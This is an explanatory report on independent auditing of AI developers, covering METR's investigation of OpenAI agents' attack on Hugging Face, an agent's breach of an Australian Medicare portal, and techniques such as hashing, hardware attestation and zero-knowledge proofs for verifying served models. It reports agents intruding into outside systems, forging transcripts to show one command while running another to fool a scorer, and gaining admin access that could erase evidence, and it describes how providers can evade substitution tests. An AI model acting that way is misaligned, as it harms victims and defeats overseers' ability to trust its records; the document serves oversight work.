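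Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. Under the terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and supplied all the logs. It could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free, a benefit it valued at roughly $400,000. It could not itself take data from OpenAI's systems, but it could ask for more, which OpenAI provided several times.

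The first batch contained about 80 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and wrote. OpenAI soon added about 200 more, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 15 messages about the attack from its copy of the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. It found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that METR's files covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

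OpenAI then ran a simple search for the name of the message board and gave METR 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR tested another sample of 100 messages and concluded that it now had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant board activity. Many transcripts had gaps, so METR estimated that it had a record of a little over 90 percent of what the agents did on the board.

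This is a good test, because hiding an agent would have required removing its transcript, its messages and the other agents' replies. It isn't conclusive, since OpenAI supplied both sets of records, and Wirecard's 200 million payment records had also matched its partners' statements. But the first comparison showed that transcripts were missing from OpenAI's selection, and OpenAI confirmed this and supplied most of them. A company with something to hide in those transcripts would more likely have disputed the test or accepted METR's offer to publish with the smaller set.

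The agents had tampered with the records as well. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had also gained administrator access to the computers running it, so they might have deleted messages. An AI system under audit may therefore have altered the evidence about itself, a risk that doesn't arise when an auditor checks cash.

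METR had far more text than it could read in the time available, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made some of the behaviour look more innocent than it was. METR did not notice the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

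The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Several said that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and one said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed each other's requests. Both points concerned training, which METR had agreed not to investigate. So the interviews were useful even though OpenAI employed the witnesses, but METR could not check their accounts against the training records.

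Most of what the public knows about those earlier months therefore comes from OpenAI. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company's report dated the behaviour to May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI also admitted in the report that it had missed several warning signs before the attack. These admissions are fairly believable because they embarrass the company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. That claim favours OpenAI, and METR did not check it. METR thought some of those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing them was outside its agreement.

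### Records that the victims held

Hugging Face had its own records, so this case, unusually, had an outside custodian. Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

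Hugging Face later released a technical history of the attack, which METR could compare with OpenAI's logs. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents on 13 July, and the transcripts matched that account.

But a victim's records show what an intruder did and may not show why. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's account, wrote that the agents had been looking for answers to the benchmark. METR had the agents' written reasoning, which only OpenAI could supply. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure that their tasks were impossible.

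In Australia, by contrast, the developer discovered the breach before the victim did. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, did not notice. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to documents tabled in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon.

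For about four weeks, OpenAI knew about a breach that the victim didn't know about. An evaluator who asked for a list of incidents at the end of August would have depended on OpenAI to include this one. METR published its Hugging Face report on 26 August, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. METR therefore had no reason to cover the Medicare breach, and its readers would not have learned of it from the report. OpenAI probably didn't choose those limits to hide the breach, because the two sides agreed on them on 29 July, before OpenAI's review found the breach in mid-August, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

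OpenAI's description of the breach also changed. In its September email, OpenAI reported "no evidence" that the model had accessed credentials. In a later statement, which IT-Online reproduces, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more as its review continued. It said both times that the model did not reach patients' records, but this conclusion rests mainly on OpenAI's own review unless Services Australia's logs can confirm it.

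The delay was a serious failure, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry on 6 October that the response was "not good enough". He said the company would now notify victims immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). But OpenAI did report a breach that might otherwise have stayed secret, and Wirecard's managers never volunteered anything comparable. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia would also investigate why its own systems had missed the intrusion, which matters because an outside custodian is useful to an evaluator only if it checks its records.

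### Why developers restrict access

According to The Decoder's summary, METR says outside investigators of an incident like the one at Hugging Face should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In August 2026 METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but it could not run the main model, and the training data was out of scope.

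OpenAI had a strong reason to lock the model away. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model afterwards, and that even its own researchers could not use it. Running it again for outsiders would have meant relying on a new test environment to contain agents that had just broken out of the last one. Security also limits what a developer can publish about its defences, because attackers can read system cards.

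Confidentiality is another reason to withhold evidence. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let METR publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. Rivals could learn a good deal from such text about how OpenAI trains its models. METR itself left some of OpenAI's search terms out of its report because they mentioned other companies' services that nobody had yet publicly connected to the attack. Those companies had a reasonable claim to privacy.

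Collecting files for an evaluator also takes staff time that could go to repairing the security hole, and OpenAI was still investigating the attack. It told METR that it did not have the time or computing power to reconstruct exactly when the agents acted. When METR first asked for a broader set of records, OpenAI replied that compiling them would take much longer. It later supplied a narrower set than METR had asked for, but it proved nearly complete.

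These reasons are much better than EY's reason for not asking the Singapore bank. Citadelle could have waived bank secrecy with a signature, and the bank would only have had to reveal a balance. A developer that lets a dangerous model or its training methods escape can't take them back.

Evaluators also have reasons to be accommodating. METR wrote that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern had influenced some of its decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. Unlike EY, METR had no fee to lose, but it needed OpenAI's permission to come back.

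## Ways to obtain AI evidence that the developer cannot alter

An evaluator who tested a model in June may want to know in September whether customers are getting the same one. Checking this is about as close as AI evaluation comes to confirming a bank balance, because the question has a definite answer. It matters because tests of one model are of little use to people who receive another, as the Llama 4 episode showed. The evaluator can check in several ways, which differ mainly in how much trust in the developer they still require.

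### Records outside the company

Customers can supply some of this evidence, because each has the questions it sent and the replies it received. An evaluator could ask a few customers to send test questions from their own accounts, then compare the replies with those from June. To falsify the result, the developer would have to recognise the test questions among its other traffic.

Cloud companies may hold better evidence. Platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry sell access to models from several developers, and a cloud company that runs a model on its own computers should know when the model's files last changed. It would probably need the developer's permission to tell an auditor, as a bank needs its customer's. Some cloud companies own stakes in the developers whose models they host, so they are less neutral than OCBC was about Wirecard. If a developer serves most of its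 customers from computers it controls, the cloud company can only provide evidence about the model the other customers use.

A victim's records can help establish what an AI agent did in an incident, as Hugging Face's did, but the victim will rarely know which version of a model attacked it.

### Tests that the evaluator runs

METR's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is a typical pre-release test. METR (2026) had access through Anthropic's API for ten business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. Such a test is good evidence of how the model behind the API behaved during those ten days. To find out whether customers get the same model, METR would have to repeat the tasks after release, preferably from an ordinary paid account that Anthropic couldn't link to METR.

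A dishonest provider could still pass if it recognised the questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that spots well-known benchmark questions, sends them to the genuine model, and answers all other questions with a cheaper one. New questions that look like ordinary work are much harder to recognise.

### Comparing the replies

Cai and colleagues tried several ways of catching a provider that serves a different model from the one it advertises. A text classifier, a program trained to recognise a model's writing style, had done well in earlier research. It told different models apart about 98 percent of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80 percent of the time. Quantised copies, whose internal numbers are rounded to make them cheaper to run, were much harder to catch.

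| Test | Result against a quantised copy |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | Right about 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing |
| Asking the model what it is | It may name its family, but questions about its size or rounding succeeded less than 5 percent of the time |
| Score on MMLU, a standard knowledge test | 78.2 percent for Llama 3 70B, 77.8 percent for the copy |

A safety evaluator may not mind if the tests fail to detect a copy that behaves almost identically to the original. It would matter much more if they missed a version with some of its safety training removed, and these results don't show how often the tests would catch one.

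Cai and colleagues also used a more sensitive test, which compares two sets of replies to the same questions. For each pair of replies, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of one). The auditor then adds the average count within the first set to the average within the second, and subtracts twice the average across the sets. If replies match at 10 positions on average within each set but at only 8 across them, the result is 10 + 10 − 16 = 4. Two sets from the same model should give a result near zero. To judge whether 4 is large, the auditor shuffles the replies between the sets a thousand times and recalculates the result each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a result at least that large, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

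This test detected the quantised copy less than 20 percent of the time with smaller models. It did better with larger models, but its detection rate fell when the provider mixed replies from the original and the copy. When the copy produced only a fifth of the replies, the test flagged the provider about 5 percent of the time, which is also how often it would flag an honest provider.

A pass is then weak evidence that the provider is honest. An honest provider passes 95 percent of the time. If a cheating provider passes 80 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2. If it also passes 95 percent of the time, the ratio is 1, the same as for a bank letter that the company carried itself.

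A larger sample would catch more cheats but also pick up more innocent differences. Cai and colleagues ran two small models on their own machines with the randomness switched off and put the same 100 questions to commercial services offering those models. The replies never matched exactly, probably because the services used different software and hardware.

Log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token, are much more revealing. But the auditor needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison, and the provider has to disclose the numbers. In March 2025, OpenAI disclosed them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, while Anthropic disclosed none.

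*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test for relays, services that resell access to other companies' models. The test compares a relay's replies with a reference profile, which was built for each of 16 models, including some from the Claude and GPT families. For a closed model, the profile has to come from the developer's own service, so the test can expose a dishonest relay but not a developer that has changed the model for everyone. An evaluator who had saved replies from before the change would at least have a record of how the model behaved then.

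### Fixing a fingerprint before the test

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine its replies. A standard program can reduce the file of weights to a short string called a hash. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. So if a developer publishes the hash before the evaluation starts, in a place the developer can't edit, it can't later pass off another file as the one tested. Publishing the hash takes almost no effort and reveals nothing useful about the weights.

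A hash identifies a file, but customers see only replies, so a developer could publish the hash of one model and answer customers with another. The same weights can also behave differently under different hidden instructions, filters or limits on reasoning, so the hash has to cover the software and settings too. The evaluator then needs some way to confirm that the computer answering customers is running what was hashed.

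### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor signs a statement of which code and data it has loaded, using a secret key that can't be copied out of the chip. An outsider can check the signature with the chip vendor's public key.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this technique:

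1. The sealed area starts up and proves to both sides which software it is running.
2. The developer sends in its weights and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted, so neither side sees the other's material.
3. The software computes hashes of the model and the test, runs the test, and publishes the score in a public log with a signed statement tying it to the hashes.
4. When a customer later asks a question, another sealed area loads the model and checks its hash against the log. If they differ, it stops. Otherwise the customer receives the reply with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score.

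The fourth step is the check the evaluator wanted in September, and any customer can make it.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small Llama model, quantised to fit, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, and produced fewer than two tokens a second. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs these models, produced 202. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed area, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. The sealed version therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the processors without a sealed area.

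Most of that slowdown came from using ordinary processors. Cai and colleagues tested a small Llama model on one of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which has its own sealed mode. The sealed mode reduced output by less than 3 percent with 64 requests at once and by about 15 percent with a single request. But the largest models need many GPUs working together, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology did not yet support this.

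The evaluator still has to trust the chip's vendor, and researchers have found several ways to attack sealed areas. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on different vendors' hardware, so that a forger would have to break every vendor's chip. But breaking any one chip would then be enough to leak the developer's weights or the auditor's questions.

Their design also lets a developer audit a quantised copy and serve the full model. The signed statements prove that the developer made the copy from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In their tests, the quantised model scored 51.4 percent on MMLU and the full model scored 58.9 percent, though part of that gap may come from other differences in the setup.

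Attestation, like electronic bank confirmation, can show where an answer came from but not whether anyone asked the right question. For example, a signature on a safety test score doesn't show that the test was any good.

### A proof with each reply

In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. For each reply, it can compute a zero-knowledge proof, a file that lets a checker verify that the committed weights produce that reply without seeing the weights. If another model produced the reply, the check fails. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) mentions evaluators among those who need this, because they can't otherwise confirm that the model they tested is the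 one in service.

A provider can produce such a proof only if it has what it claims to have, as with the test transfer that EY demanded from Wirecard.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the leaderboard dispute. The provider spends about 39 minutes preparing the commitment, which then covers some 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in roughly 20 seconds. Producing proofs takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally. This is still much faster than an earlier system, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's figure cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At its reported speed of 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

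*NanoZK* (2026), which describes another proof system, suggests that providers prove only a sample of their replies. The provider must not know in advance which replies the auditor will pick. Suppose a provider cheats on a fifth of its replies, and an auditor picks 20 at random and demands proofs. The chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, so the auditor would almost certainly catch a mixture that the statistical test missed. Proving one reply in a thousand would add only 7 to 9 percent to the GPU time.

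None of this is ready for commercial use. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than many real conversations. It also proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no randomness, while commercial services use different arithmetic and usually some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies fully matched what the provable version would have produced. A provider would therefore have to change how it serves the model, or accept a looser check that leaves more room to substitute another model. Anthropic has announced no plan to use FlashProve in its own products.

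Competing systems have other gaps. *NanoZK* measured proofs only for very small pieces of a model and estimated the rest. *Sable* (2026) gives exact proofs, but each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove replies from commercial services without changing how they run, which would remove the biggest obstacle. But it is the work of a single independent researcher, and its main full-size demonstration took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Maverick.

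### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. The evaluator could look up which version the company released on a given day, compute the hash of the version running on the servers that answer customers, and question the engineers who deployed it. This needs no new technology. But the evaluator can only look where the developer allows, and has to trust the developer to show them all the servers.

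In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic has carried out a good part of its pledge. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) says the company had started to give a METR team such access. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, and METR can dispute a redaction in public.

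These terms are much better than the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered the August risk report, relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have stopped its publication, though it asked for no redactions. Under the new terms, METR could probably check which model customers get, unless Anthropic treats the live servers as customer data. Even then, METR could buy access like any customer and compare the replies with those of the model it had examined inside the company.

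Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its programme, which covers four organisations, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of these projects, as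 ITPro describes them, examines whether customers get the model that was tested.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. This seems right. An employee can talk to colleagues without asking permission, but if someone at OpenAI who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

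Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also turns an employee's account into a company statement, which is weaker evidence when the company has something to hide. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to attest, and readers should take such a refusal seriously.

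### Secrets

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but this term comes from Apollo's own announcement. The developers' worry about leaks is real, however, and METR's latest work at Anthropic shows how much the public can lose because of it.

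Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. He added that this project began before the embedded-evaluator pledge and was separate from it.

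McCandlish's argument reasonably supports keeping the evidence from the public, but not from the evaluator, and Anthropic did let METR see it. The access made a difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers have to take METR's word for this, which is better than having only Anthropic's.

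*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests methods that other industries use to handle sensitive material. Auditors can work on monitored computers at the developer's premises, or divide the audit so that no one person sees everything. In mergers, "clean teams" study a rival's confidential records and stay out of decisions where they could use that information.

Secrecy is a poor reason to refuse the narrow check on which model customers receive. A hash reveals nothing useful, and a log of which hash was in service each day reveals little more than the dates of updates.

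### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators and can decide not to invite them back. Payment can make evaluators more dependent on the developer. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR took no payment for its Opus 5.5 evaluation.

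Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee auditors. Attestation and proofs would also reduce the auditor's dependence on the company, because if anyone can verify a signed statement, it matters much less who paid the first verifier.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raises a more practical objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He is probably right about an audit of the whole company, but six people are plenty to check which model is on the servers, and a small team does best with narrow questions like this one.

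### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide AI audits into four levels, according to how much the auditor verifies and how much they accept on the company's word. Some contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main evidence | Checking the model in service | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
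| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API tests, some internal documents, company statements | Not required | The company's statements are largely true |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Logs, interviews, repeats of the company's own tests | Required, using statistical signatures | The company isn't actively deceiving them |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, records of computing use | Continuous | The monitoring itself works |
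| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Continuous, and designed to resist cheating | No one has found a wholly new way to evade the checks |

The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are very uncertain. It recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

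Level 2 is the first level that requires a direct check. At level 1, an evaluator could accept the developer's word that it tested the deployed model, as EY accepted the trustee's letters. METR's three-week evaluation of GPT-5, which included a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, fits level 1. METR's new access at Anthropic looks closer to level 2.

But the level 2 check is statistical, and a provider that mixes models can defeat at least some statistical tests. According to the paper, an audit at level 1 or 2 should catch carelessness but is less likely to catch fraud. Only level 4 would be meant for a developer as determined to deceive as Wirecard's managers were. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called level 4 infeasible at present, and guessed that the methods might be ready in late 2027 if companies and governments invested soon.

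One of their proposals applies at any level. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors do when a client limits their work. An obvious case would be a developer that won't publish a hash, even though doing so takes almost no effort.

### Who can demand access

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation. Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and OpenAI cites its programme as support for its commitments under the accord. The accord is voluntary, so evaluators can't use it to gain access if a company turns them away.

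Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents aren't enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse access or give misleading answers, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

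Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission mostly gets documents that the developer has selected, though the developer can be penalized for lying. Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself, which is closer to a direct confirmation from a bank, but a test through an API would still run on the developer's servers unless the Commission asked for more access. To check whether Europeans get the model it tested, the Commission could require a hash of the model before the test and buy access anonymously afterwards. If the replies looked different, it would have the authority to ask why, whereas METR has that authority only as long as a developer agrees.

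Courts can also compel evidence. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. In an American civil suit, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, so the state may obtain logs that no evaluator has seen. But lawsuits are slow, and the model that customers were using at the time may be retired before a court sees the records.
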